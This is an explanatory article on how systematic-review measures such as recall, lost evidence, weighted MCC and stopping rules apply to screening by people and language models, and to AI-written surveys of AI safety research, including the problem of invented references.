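# Testing AI-written surveys of AI safety research for omitted and invented studies, using measures from systematic review

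## How systematic reviews select studies and how language models write surveys

A systematic review is a literature review whose authors search for, select and report studies by a stated protocol. The method took hold in medicine, where a review that overlooks a few trials can lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment, and reviewers there have long measured how many relevant studies their searches and screeners miss. Surveys in computer science are usually less formal, with the author reading widely, picking what seems important and arranging it. Since about 2024, researchers have built systems that use large language models to write surveys of this kind. These surveys can omit important studies or cite ones that don't exist, and both errors are hard to spot from the text alone.

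### The steps of a systematic review

Cochrane, which produces many of the best-known medical reviews, teaches its reviewers to work in a fixed order. Its training slides, *Searching for studies* (2022), list ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished review. Reviewers settle the question and the eligibility criteria before they search, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria to fit studies they already like.

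In *The AI risk repository*, for example, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reviewed how existing frameworks classify the risks of AI. They registered a protocol in April 2024. They included documents that proposed a new classification of AI risks across several sectors and locations, and excluded commentaries, theses, book chapters and anything not in English. They added two exclusion criteria after registration and disclosed the change. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, recommends disclosing such changes.

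For the database search, they combined words for AI, frameworks and risk into a single query and ran it on Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and on seven preprint archives. Such a search returns records, which Page and colleagues define as the title or abstract of a report. A report is a document that describes an investigation, called a study, and one study can have several reports. The records returned make up the candidate pool, which held 17,288 here, including those added through citation searching and early advice from experts.

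In the next step, title-and-abstract screening, two reviewers typically read each record independently and mark it for inclusion or exclusion. JBI, a review-methods institute at the University of Adelaide, asks for at least two people at this step and at the later full-text check in its manual page *4.2.6 Selection of studies*. Slattery and colleagues first had their two screeners practise on the same 23 records, and the screeners agreed on 21. In the full-text check, the team read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

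Only 21 of those 43 came from the database search. Experts suggested nine, and the other 13 came from citation searching, in which reviewers check the works that a known study cites and the later works that cite it. Cochrane's *Technical Supplement to Chapter 4* (2024) explains that citation searching can find studies that a keyword query misses, because it does not depend on guessing an author's vocabulary. Experts recommended more documents up to December 2025, bringing the total to 74.

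The last step is synthesis, which in a medical review often means a meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically. Slattery and colleagues instead extracted 1,725 risks from their documents and sorted them into two taxonomies. They also published the number of documents at each stage, so readers can see how many they discarded and when.

### Software that reorders the pool or judges each record

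*Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* estimates that a systematic review takes more than 1,000 hours of labour, and lists title-and-abstract screening among the three most time-consuming parts. In technology-assisted review, software ranks or classifies records during screening so that people read fewer of them.

The most popular technique is active learning. A reviewer labels a small set of records as relevant or irrelevant. A program fits a statistical model to those labels, scores every unread record and moves those most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. The reviewer then labels the next few records, the program refits its model, and the cycle repeats. Reordering loses no studies if people still read the whole queue. Covidence, a widely used review platform, works this way, according to *Comparing the performance of narrow vs. broad search strategies*.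 Other software applies a stopping rule and excludes the remaining records unread.

A stopping rule determines when reviewers have found enough relevant records to end screening. Stopping early saves labour but risks missing relevant records. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, point out that nobody knows how many relevant records the pool holds until all of it has been read. A reviewer who stops at record 5,000 knows how many relevant records have appeared, but can only estimate what share of the total they represent.

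The AI risk review ran into this problem. Slattery and colleagues began with 264 randomly chosen records as training data and a simple model based on word frequencies. They planned to stop screening once they had met four conditions, including a run of 50 irrelevant records and the appearance of four key papers they already knew. They met the other conditions, but one of the four papers had not appeared because the model had ranked it several thousand records further down. They attributed this to a bug and switched to a neural network that compares the meaning of texts, which placed the missing paper within its first two records. They noticed the failure because they had named the paper beforehand. They would not have noticed if the model had missed an equally relevant paper that nobody on the team knew about, and in the end they left 9,343 records unscreened.

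A newer approach avoids the cycle of labelling and refitting. Reviewers give a language model the eligibility criteria and ask whether to include each record in the pool, one at a time. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025), a set of recommendations for evaluating such screening, advises sending records with unusable answers to a human and counting them as kept, since a careful review team would do the same with a doubtful case. Cochrane, JBI and two other review organisations now accept AI in the reviews they publish, provided that humans oversee it and authors report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*).

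### Counting what a screener misses

Evaluators test a screener, human or machine, by comparing its decisions with a set of decisions they treat as correct. Every record falls into one of four cells in a table called the confusion matrix. Suppose a pool holds 2,000 records, of which 50 are relevant, and a tool keeps 300, of which 48 are relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
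| Kept | 48 (true positives, TP) | 252 (false positives, FP) | 300 |
| Discarded | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 1,698 (true negatives, TN) | 1,700 |
| Total | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the tool keeps: TP / (TP + FN) = 48 / 50 = 96%.
- Lost evidence is the share it misses: 1 − recall = 4%.
- Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant: TP / (TP + FP) = 48 / 300 = 16%.
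- Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it discards: TN / (TN + FP) = 1,698 / 1,950 = 87%.

A precision as low as 16% does little harm here, because the reviewers read 300 records instead of 2,000 and discard the 252 irrelevant ones at the next stage. The two false negatives are more serious, because nobody will look at them again. Madeyski and colleagues therefore weight the two errors differently and, as an illustration, count one missed study as heavily as ten false alarms.

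The choice of ratio can decide which tool scores better. Suppose a stricter tool keeps 60 records from the same pool, 40 of them relevant, and so misses 10 of the 50 relevant studies. If a missed study counts as much as ten false alarms, the stricter tool's weighted error total is 10 × 10 + 20 = 120, against 2 × 10 + 252 = 272 for the more inclusive tool. The more inclusive tool has the lower total only when a missed study counts as much as more than 29 false alarms. Madeyski and colleagues leave the ratio to the people who will use the review, because the harm of a missed study varies with the field and the kind of review.

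Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when relevant records are rare. The tool in the table scores 87.3%, but a tool that discarded all 2,000 records would score 97.5%. Madeyski and colleagues cite a test in which gemma:7b, a small open model, found none of the 172 relevant records in a pool of 4,496 and still had an accuracy of 96.17% and perfect specificity.

### How a language model writes a survey

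The simplest way to get a survey from a language model is to ask for one and let the model write it without looking anything up. The model produces references the same way it produces the rest of its text, from patterns it learned in training, so it can produce a reference that only resembles real ones as readily as a real one. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) separates three outcomes when a model has to supply a reference: it invents one, it declines, or it names a real paper and gets the details wrong. In earlier tests, models invented from 18% to 95% of their references, depending on the model and on how the testers asked, according to the literature review in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026).

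The same literature review describes a finding that the accuracy of references a model produces from memory rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that papers on similar subjects interfere with one another in a model's memory, so that details of one get attached to another. A survey written from memory is therefore likely to get well-known papers right and to garble or omit recent and little-cited ones. Invented references also reach the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 non-existent citations.

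Systems built to write surveys search for papers before they write. In the common design, a program retrieves papers, plans the survey and then writes it. *DeepSurvey* (2026) traces this design to a system named AutoSurvey. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four tasks: collecting papers, outlining the survey, assigning papers to sections, and writing.

Collecting papers looks much like technology-assisted review without the human reviewer. In SurveyWeave, a language model writes several queries and runs them on an outside collection such as arXiv, the main preprint archive for computer science. The survey cannot include a work missing from that collection, however relevant it is. The search typically returns thousands or tens of thousands of candidates. The language model labels about 500 of them, a statistical model that needs little compute is trained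 on those labels and ranks the rest, and the language model then judges the ranked papers in batches of 100. It stops after two consecutive batches with fewer than 4% relevant papers. Callaghan and colleagues object to rules of this type because the user must choose a threshold without knowing what recall it will produce. If 1% of 5,000 unread papers were relevant, the survey would miss 50 relevant papers, and readers could not detect the omission from the finished text.

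SurveyWeave also adds the background papers that the papers already collected cite most often, which favours works that are already well known. It adds at most 16 times the square root of the size of the core set, or 320 papers for a core of 400.

More studies can drop out at the outline stage. *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds its outline from at most 50 references, so a line of research missing from those 50 may never get a heading. The system then gives the writer of each subsection at most a quarter of the available papers, with a minimum of three and a maximum of 150. For a review with 70 references, about the average in one of the paper's test sets, the limit is 17 papers. A paper that fits no subsection well may not reach any writer, and writers can still leave out papers they receive.

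A model can still invent references while writing, even when the system has supplied real papers. LiRA's agents cite each source by its full title instead of a number, which helps the model keep to the list it was given, and a later step turns the titles into numbered references. Go and colleagues redacted any invented titles before scoring the surveys, to keep the comparison fair. A model can also cite a real paper for something the paper does not contain, which checking titles will not catch.

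Earlier systems ran each stage once, so a paper missed in the search was not recovered later. SurveyWeave lets later stages send work back to earlier ones. It uses several agents, each a language model with its own task and memory. One manages the papers, another the outline and another the text. If a section lacks evidence, the agent that manages the papers can search again. This should recover some omitted studies, but only when their absence leaves a section noticeably short of evidence.

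The number of references gives a rough first indication of how many studies a survey omits. *SurveyLens* (2026) compares surveys by eleven systems with surveys by people. AutoSurvey cited as many works as people did, in texts four times as long. The other ten systems cited a third as many or fewer. Shorter texts explain some of this gap. Google's Gemini research agent wrote about a third as many words as people did and cited about a third as many works. But SurveyX wrote more than twice as many words as people did and cited 22% as many works.

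### AI safety research and where it appears

AI safety research examines how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Slattery and colleagues include systems that pursue goals that conflict with people's, dangerous capabilities such as deception or cyberattack, unreliable behaviour, and the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its outputs. They also include AI welfare and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

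Much of this work appears outside journals. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review, and often revise later. Grey literature is work that organisations and individuals issue outside the usual publishing channels. In AI safety, it includes forum posts, laboratory reports and system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Cochrane warns that grey literature is hard to search systematically because it comes in many formats, is spread across many sites and has no agreed search method. Of the 74 documents in the AI risk review, 26 were preprints and 15 were reports, together more than half. The review covers classifications of risk, many written for policymakers, so the proportions may differ in technical safety research.

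Measures from systematic review are harder to apply to a survey of AI safety research written by a language model. A screening test starts from a pool of candidate records in which someone has already marked the relevant ones. A finished survey has only its bibliography, so an evaluator must decide what it should have cited before calculating recall. Invented references raise a separate difficulty because they were never in any candidate pool, so the confusion matrix has no cell for them.

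## What human screeners and screening software achieve

Evaluators usually judge screening software against people, ideally two who each read every record independently. People also miss relevant studies, and how many they miss depends on the screener and the review. Software varies even more. In published tests, language models have found anywhere from none to all of the relevant records.

### How many studies people miss

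*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 medical reviews that one American evidence centre completed between 2010 and 2017. Two people had read each of 139,467 abstracts, and a record went on to the full-text check if either wanted to keep it. Wang and colleagues compared every individual decision with the final list of included studies and counted each mismatch as an error. The error rate was 10.76% overall, ranging from 5.76% in haematology to 21.11% in primary care.

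The 10.76% figure pools wrong exclusions with wrong inclusions, without reporting either separately, so it is not a miss rate. Only 5.48% of the records ended up in the reviews, and at least one of the two readers must have kept each of those, because a record that both rejected was dropped. Wrong exclusions can therefore account for at most half of 5.48%, or about 2.7 of the 10.76 percentage points. The remaining errors are records that a reader kept and the full-text check removed. By the same measure, a program that discarded every abstract would have an error rate of about 5.5%, roughly half the human figure. Wang and colleagues suggest that software may be good enough once it matches human error rates, but that standard makes sense only if evaluators count the two kinds of error separately.

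*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) covers four evaluations of people who screened alone. In most of them, the correct answers were the decisions two screeners agreed on after settling their differences. Across 23 screenings by nine people, the median share of relevant studies missed was 5%, ranging from 0 to 58%. The six experienced screeners missed a median of 3%, and the three less experienced ones 13%. Over all the screenings combined, the screeners missed 53 of 733 relevant studies, or 7%.

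The 58% comes from one person who missed 11 of the 19 relevant studies in a review, while a more experienced colleague missed two. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suspect that the review's question was too vague and left a lot to the screener's interpretation. For seven screenings, the evaluators also recalculated the meta-analyses without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three, all done by the same less experienced screener, who missed 11 of 19, 7 of 36 and 3 of 18 studies. In the other four, experienced screeners missed between 0% and 11% of the studies, and the findings hardly changed. Missing 3 of 18 studies substantially changed one review's findings, while missing 2 of 19 hardly changed another's, so the harm depends on which studies are missed as well as how many.

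Other sources can turn up many of the studies that screeners miss. Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, had three people independently screen the results of each of 11 searches at a German institute that assesses medical treatments. The median share of relevant studies missed was 0%, with a range of 0 to 100%. The 100% came from a search with a single relevant study, which one screener overlooked. The screeners wrongly excluded 29 studies in total. Reference lists, study registries and other sources that the institute checks anyway contained 24 of them, and the remaining five would not have changed any conclusion. This time the more experienced screeners made more errors. Those with more than ten earlier screenings wrongly excluded 2.2 times as many studies as those with three to ten,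 adjusted for group size.

All of these studies treat a review team's joint decision as correct, so they cannot show what the whole team missed. Madeyski and colleagues call for research on how many studies standard two-person screening misses, which would provide a proper human benchmark for software.

### The 95% target and when to stop

A common target for screening software is 95% recall, which allows two misses among the 50 relevant records in the example pool above. The experienced screeners' median loss of 3% would meet this target, but the less experienced screeners' 13% would not. Of the studies that Madeyski and colleagues reviewed, one requires at least 95% recall, and another suggests 95% recall with about 50% precision.

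Evaluators can use a finished review to check whether a program reached this target. A team in the middle of a new review does not know the total number of relevant studies, which is the main reason stopping rules remain disputed. Callaghan and colleagues argue that a usable rule must let reviewers choose a target recall and show how confident they can be of having reached it. At 95% confidence, the rule should stop too early in no more than 5% of trials, whatever the dataset, model or target.

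The simple rule of stopping after a run of irrelevant records does not meet this standard. Callaghan and colleagues cite simulations that applied the rule to several finished reviews, stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row. In the worst 5% of simulations, recall was 53% or lower, yet the most common amount of work saved was zero. For each review, some cutoff would have worked, but reviewers could identify it only after screening every record. As of 2024, Cochrane's handbook described ranking by software but did not recommend stopping early.

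Stopping after a fixed share of the pool is also risky. In the 2023 trial by Waffenschmidt and colleagues, some screeners used EPPI Reviewer or Rayyan, two programs that move likely relevant records to the front. Halfway through the pool, EPPI Reviewer had shown its users 88% of the relevant records on average, and Rayyan 66%. The lowest figures at that point were 43% for EPPI Reviewer and 0% for Rayyan.

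Other rules estimate the unknown total. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, borrow a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from repeated catches. If many animals turn up only once, many others have probably escaped every catch. In its simplest form, Chao's estimator estimates the number never caught as f₁² / (2 × f₂), where f₁ is the number caught exactly once and f₂ the number caught exactly twice. For example, if ten animals are caught once and ten are caught twice, the estimate is that five were never caught. Bron and colleagues use a group of models in place of the repeated catches, and their rule performed well in simulations on several datasets. Callaghan and colleagues caution that such results can depend on the datasets and settings a developer picks, and that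 independent comparisons of stopping rules are missing.

In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) don't use a recall target. They work with reviews of diagnostic tests, where each study adds to an estimate of a test's accuracy. Their program updates the estimate after every relevant study and stops once the 95% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of a threshold that matters for the decision, such as a sensitivity of 75%. They tried the rule on 135 outcomes from Cochrane reviews. For questions about a test's false positive rate, it stopped after finding an average of 31% of the relevant studies and reached the same decision as the full evidence 97% of the time. For questions about sensitivity, the figures were 42% and 93%.

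A review can evidently miss most of the relevant studies and still answer a yes-or-no question correctly. But the new rule compares less favourably with older ones than these numbers suggest. One older rule stops when new relevant studies become scarce. On the sensitivity questions, it spared reviewers from reading 75% of the documents, against 74% for the new rule. It also found 91% of the relevant studies, and its answer matched the full evidence 98% of the time. The new rule saved more reading on the false positive rate questions, 85% against 75%, and was better at detecting when there was too little evidence to decide. But it needs a number to update, which a survey covering many kinds of research rarely has.

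### Putting a price on a missed study

A tool that saves a lot of reading may do so by discarding relevant studies. Work saved over sampling is a measure that tries to account for this. It takes the share of the pool that nobody has to read and subtracts the share that reviewers could have skipped by reading records in random order until they reached the same recall:

Work saved over sampling = (TN + FN) / N − (1 − recall)

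Here N is the number of records in the pool. The tool in the earlier table discards 1,700 of 2,000 records, or 85%, and has a recall of 96%, so it scores 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81. A tool that keeps every record or discards every record scores 0.

The formula gives each missed study a weight that nobody chooses. Discarding an irrelevant record raises the score by 1/N. Discarding a relevant one also raises it by 1/N but lowers it by 1/R, where R is the number of relevant records in the pool. A missed study therefore counts as much as N/R − 1 false alarms, or 39 in the example. If the same pool held 500 relevant records, the weight would fall to three, even if each study mattered just as much to the review. The stricter tool described earlier, which kept 60 records and missed 10 of the 50 studies, scores 0.77. That is lower than the more inclusive tool's score, but the stricter tool ranks higher when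 a missed study counts as ten false alarms.

Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers on screening with language models. Five claimed that it saves work, but none of those five assigned a penalty to missed studies. Callaghan and colleagues say that researchers should claim such savings only if they have also tested a way of deciding when to stop screening, because reviewers cannot save the work without one.

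For ranking tools, Madeyski and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between a tool's decisions and the correct ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

The MCC is 1 for a perfect tool, about 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that gets every record wrong. It is undefined when a tool keeps every record or none. In the example, the stricter tool scores higher than the inclusive one, 0.72 against 0.36, because the MCC treats a missed study and a false alarm alike.

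Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted version, which multiplies the two counts of relevant records, TP and FN, by a weight before applying the same formula. With a weight of 10, the inclusive tool scores 0.73 and the stricter one 0.84. The inclusive tool moves ahead at a weight of 29. Madeyski and colleagues suggest 10 as a default but say they have no independent rationale for it. One of the studies they reviewed counts a missed study as 30 false alarms, and with that weight the inclusive tool would score higher.

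Even the weighted score can be higher for a tool that misses more relevant studies. In one software-engineering review, ChatGPT rated each record on a scale, and the researchers compared two cut-offs. The stricter cut-off missed 16 relevant studies instead of 14, but its weighted MCC was higher (0.33 against 0.20) because it correctly discarded 18 more irrelevant records. An evaluator who cares about missed studies has to report lost evidence next to any combined score.

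### Language models as screeners

Delgado-Chaves and colleagues tested 18 models on three medical reviews, including the model described earlier that reached 96% accuracy without finding a single relevant study. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review, the model missed more than half of the relevant studies. The lowest share missed was 14%. Larger models were not always better. On the review with 172 relevant records, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters missed 73% of them and one with 8 billion missed 52%, yet both had an MCC of 0.29.

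SESR-Eval, a benchmark from software engineering, is much larger, with 34,528 records, 4,197 of them relevant, from 24 published reviews. Madeyski and colleagues single out one review with 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant, because the choice of measure there decides which model looks best. The last two columns are calculated from the counts they report.

| Model | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC | Lost evidence | Records kept | Work saved over sampling |
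|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 63.3% | 402 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 43.9% | 620 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 5.8% | 2,228 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.9% | 8,103 | 0.14 |

A team that picked the most accurate model would lose 63.3% of the relevant studies and have 402 records left to read. GPT-4o lost only 5.8% but left 2,228 records to read. GPT-4.1 nano lost even less, but only because it kept most of the records. In 12 of the 22 reviews where both the ordinary and weighted versions of the MCC have a value, the model that scored best on the weighted version was different from the one that scored best on the ordinary version, and had higher recall.

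Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, repeated the test with eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Running the six more expensive models on every record would have cost an estimated $6,500, so they compared all eight on a sample of 1,726 records. The average MCC across the 24 reviews rose only from 0.347 for seven older models to 0.365 for the newer ones. When they pooled the records instead, so that large reviews counted for more, the average fell from 0.433 to 0.412. Two of the newer models also screened the full set. There, the average rose from 0.294 to 0.309 across reviews and fell from 0.429 to 0.405 across pooled records.

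The newer models also missed more of the relevant records in the pooled sample, 59% on average compared with 49% for the older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest MCC of all 15 models, 0.46, because 75% of the records it kept were relevant, but it missed 62% of the relevant ones. GPT-4o scored 0.44 and missed 36%. Much of the change between generations is therefore a shift towards stricter decisions. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, and developers have since released stronger models, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

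A model's instructions may affect how many relevant studies it misses as much as the choice of model does. Syriani and colleagues told GPT-3.5, which is older than any model in SESR-Eval, to lean towards keeping records. In the reanalysis by Madeyski and colleagues, it missed between 10.5% and 26.2% of the relevant studies in five software-engineering reviews. The newer models were tested on different reviews, so the comparison is loose, but a model that misses half of the relevant studies under one prompt might miss far fewer under another.

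Some medical results are much better, though medical subject matter alone does not guarantee good results. Cao and colleagues built otto-SR, a system of language-model agents that screens records and extracts data, and used it to reproduce 12 Cochrane reviews. In *meta-pipe*, which describes a different system for automating reviews, Lin and Yeh (2026) give otto-SR's screening sensitivity as 96.7%, above the usual 95% target, but note that the evaluation used a language model as the judge. Among other high figures from earlier work, Huotala and colleagues cite a study of health technology assessments in which language models found every relevant record and correctly discarded at least 85.6% of the irrelevant ones. They also cite a test on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews in which GPT-5.1's recall ranged from 0.32 to 0.72.

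Tests on published reviews are also risky because the model's training data may include the finished review and its list of selected studies, so the model could recognise the answers. Madeyski and colleagues found only one study of past reviews that deliberately used material newer than the model it tested.

### Why results differ more between reviews than between models

In the full SESR-Eval benchmark, the choice of model mattered much less than how hard the review was to screen. Average loss ranged from 34% to 62% across models and from 18% to 85% across reviews. Average MCC ranged from 0.27 to 0.31 across models and from −0.11 to 0.64 across reviews.

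One reason is that screeners work from titles and abstracts, which often lack the information needed to apply a criterion. An abstract rarely gives the year or place of publication, for example. Other criteria use terms that the review defines only in its full text, or combine several conditions in one sentence. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous, as "CI" can mean continuous integration or confidence interval. If a review requires a paper to meet every criterion, one wrong judgement is enough to exclude it.

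Huotala and colleagues tested whether clearer criteria would help by rewriting those of seven reviews on which the models had struggled. They spelled out abbreviations, split compound criteria, turned negative statements into positive ones and removed anything that a screener could not judge from an abstract. Eight models then screened 448 records again. Recall improved slightly, so the wording explains only part of the problem. Some judgements probably depend on knowledge that the original reviewers shared but never wrote down.

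The pools of records also differ. In two of the 24 reviews every record is relevant, and in a third review 86% are. An ordinary database search does not return such a pool, so someone had probably already removed the obviously irrelevant records and left the harder decisions. That cannot be the whole explanation either, because the models lost 74% of the evidence in one of the all-relevant reviews and 21% in the other.

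Adding a second model may help less than adding a second person. Huotala and colleagues found that the models agreed closely, with an average of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They point out that high agreement can mean the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a serious possibility, because the models missed about half of the relevant records and models from different developers are trained on much of the same text. Keeping every record that either of two models selects would still raise recall, but only to the extent that they miss different records.

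Recall measured in one review is therefore a weak guide to recall in the next. Madeyski and colleagues advise teams to test a model on a random sample of the new review's own records and to decide beforehand how much lost evidence they would accept. If no model meets that limit, people should do the screening.

### Screening the literature on AI risk

The AI risk review by Slattery and colleagues shows how such software performs on writing close to AI safety. They used ASReview, an open-source active learning program. As described earlier, their two screeners stopped with 9,343 of the 17,288 records unread. All the unread records came from the database search, because one team member screened everything from citation searching and experts. The two screeners had therefore read about 29% of the 13,171 database records.

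Their stopping procedure, SAFE, aims for 95% recall. Besides the earlier conditions on key papers and a run of 50 irrelevant records, it requires the team to screen more than 10% of the pool and at least twice the estimated number of relevant records. After switching to the second model, they continued until they again found 50 irrelevant records in a row. They then trained the first model on new examples, used it to reorder the records they had already rejected, and rechecked those for mistakes until another 50 in a row were irrelevant.

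These steps guard against some errors but do not measure recall. Two of the conditions only set a minimum amount of reading, and Callaghan and colleagues criticise relying on the run of 50 alone. The four key papers are the only direct check on recall. A program that found only 80% of relevant papers would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴ = 0.41), if the key papers were no easier to find than the others.

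The database search returned 13,171 records, which yielded 21 of the initial 43 documents. Citation searching and experts supplied the other 22 from only 4,192 records. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified. Not all 31 count as misses, because the database search took place in April 2024 and could not have returned anything published later.

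The database search and its screening together found 49% of the initial 43 documents. This figure reflects losses from both steps, so it is not the screening recall. Some of the other 22 documents may never have entered the pool because they did not use the query's words, while others may be among the 9,343 unread records. Checking the unread records for these 22 would show how many the screening missed. Only those would lower the screening recall, although the documents that the search missed are also unavailable to a reader of the review.

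## Which measures still work for a finished survey

Like a systematic review, a finished survey can miss relevant works in the search or wrongly exclude them in screening. Its writer can also leave out relevant works that passed screening. Screening recall measures only the omissions made during screening.

### Measures that need a list of rejected works

Suppose an evaluator has a benchmark list of 100 works, and a survey cites 80 works, 32 of which are on the list. Those numbers fill three cells of the confusion matrix: 32 true positives, 48 false positives and 68 false negatives. Survey recall is therefore 32%, lost evidence 68% and precision 40%. The F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), also needs only these three cells and is 0.36 here.

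The fourth cell, true negatives, should hold the irrelevant works that the writer considered and rejected, but nobody recorded them. Accuracy, specificity, work saved over sampling and the Matthews correlation coefficient all need that number. An evaluator could treat every work in the field that is neither cited nor listed as a correct rejection. The scores would then depend on how widely the evaluator draws the field:

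| | Field of 1,000 works | Field of 100,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| True negatives | 852 | 99,852 |
| Specificity | 94.7% | 99.95% |
| Work saved over sampling | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Both columns describe the same survey. As the field grows, specificity approaches 100% for any survey, work saved over sampling approaches recall, and the correlation coefficient approaches the square root of precision times recall. In a large enough field, specificity can't distinguish a good survey from a bad one, and the other two measures add nothing to recall and precision.

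Precision can still be calculated for a finished survey, but its meaning changes. In screening, every false positive is at least a real record. The 48 unlisted works in the example might each be irrelevant, relevant but missing from the list, or invented, and each lowers precision by the same amount.

### Survey recall as a product of steps

If a writer cites only works that came through the search and the screening, survey recall is the product of three shares:

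Survey recall = search recall × screening recall × selection rate

Search recall is the share of benchmark works that the search returns. Screening recall here is the share of those that the screener keeps, and the selection rate is the share of the kept works that the survey cites. Suppose a search returns 85% of the benchmark works, the screener keeps 95% of those, and the survey cites 40% of the kept works. Survey recall is then 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.32. The screener meets the usual 95% target, but the survey omits about two-thirds of the benchmark works. Perfect screening would raise survey recall only to 0.34, while a selection rate of 0.60 would raise it to 0.48. Survey recall can exceed the product of the three rates if the model also cites works from memory.

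Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, measured searching and citing separately. Their benchmark was a published review of 102 articles that contain the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Five AI tools searched for the articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. Two of the tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are coding agents, and they searched again after the researchers had logged in to a university library. In a separate task, both agents received all 102 articles as files and wrote a synthesis.

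| | Found without library login | Found with login | Cited when given all 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 (41%) | 82 (80%) | 27 (26%) |
| Claude Code | 15 (15%) | 79 (77%) | 79 (77%) |

Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough survey recall of 21% for Codex and 60% for Claude Code. Without the login, both would fall to about 11%, because Codex cites few of the articles it finds and Claude Code would find few to begin with. This calculation assumes an agent would cite the same share of a smaller set, which is doubtful when it has only 15 articles to write about. Each tool also ran each task only once.

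Access affected the search more than the choice of agent did. The login opened subscription journals and also got the agents past websites that had blocked them. Before it had the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals because the society's website blocked its automated requests, even though the articles are free to read after a year. The models date from the summer of 2026 and already have successors, but a better model would face the same blocks.

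Sollini, Pini and colleagues, in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, tested searching and screening together. They compared six models with their own systematic review of a radioactive treatment for metastatic prostate cancer. The human team started from 4,362 records, assessed 24 in detail and included 18 studies. Each model received the same plain prompt and the review's eligibility criteria, and had to find the studies in PubMed, the main index of medical literature.

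In the second of two rounds, in April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research found 13 of the 18 studies and listed nothing else, which gave it a recall of 72%, lost evidence of 28% and a precision of 100%. ChatGPT found nine studies, Grok eight, Mistral's Le Chat three and DeepSeek two. Claude had no access to PubMed in that set-up, and its output stated this. Two months earlier, an older Gemini model had found none of the 18 and invented 30 papers. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. With only 18 studies, each one also changes recall by more than five percentage points.

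The 13 studies are those the best model had available to cite, so 72% is not its survey recall. Sollini and colleagues tested the writing separately by giving every model the correct 18 articles and asking for a full paper. Only Claude's draft had a reference section, so an evaluator could not have calculated survey recall for the others.

In some systems built to write surveys, nearly all of the loss happens in the search. *InsightRAG* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that follows citations between papers, using what authors wrote about each other's work to decide which links to follow. On ten computer science topics, each with a human survey as the benchmark, it retrieved 41% of the works that the human surveys cited. No other system or search method tested retrieved more than 11%. The system retrieved 1,879 papers and its ten finished surveys contained 1,717 references,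 so it can have lost little by choosing among the retrieved papers. Better selection could not have raised its survey recall above 41%.

### How length limits recall

If a survey cites n works and the benchmark list holds B works, with n smaller than B, the survey's recall cannot exceed n / B. The AI safety literature contains 2,328 works by one count, which the next section explains. Against a list of that size, a survey that cites 200 works could reach a recall of at most 200 / 2,328 = 8.6%, even if every citation were on the list.

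Low recall against a list of that size is weak evidence about the writer's choices. If 140 of the 200 cited works are on the list, recall is 6.0%. Dividing that by the maximum possible recall, 8.6%, gives 70%, which is the survey's precision (140 / 200). Correcting recall for length in this way always gives precision when the list is longer than the bibliography.

The ceiling also distorts comparisons between systems. Most systems in the SurveyLens comparison cited at most a third as many works as people did, so their recall against a human bibliography of average length could not exceed about 33%, even if every work they cited appeared in it.

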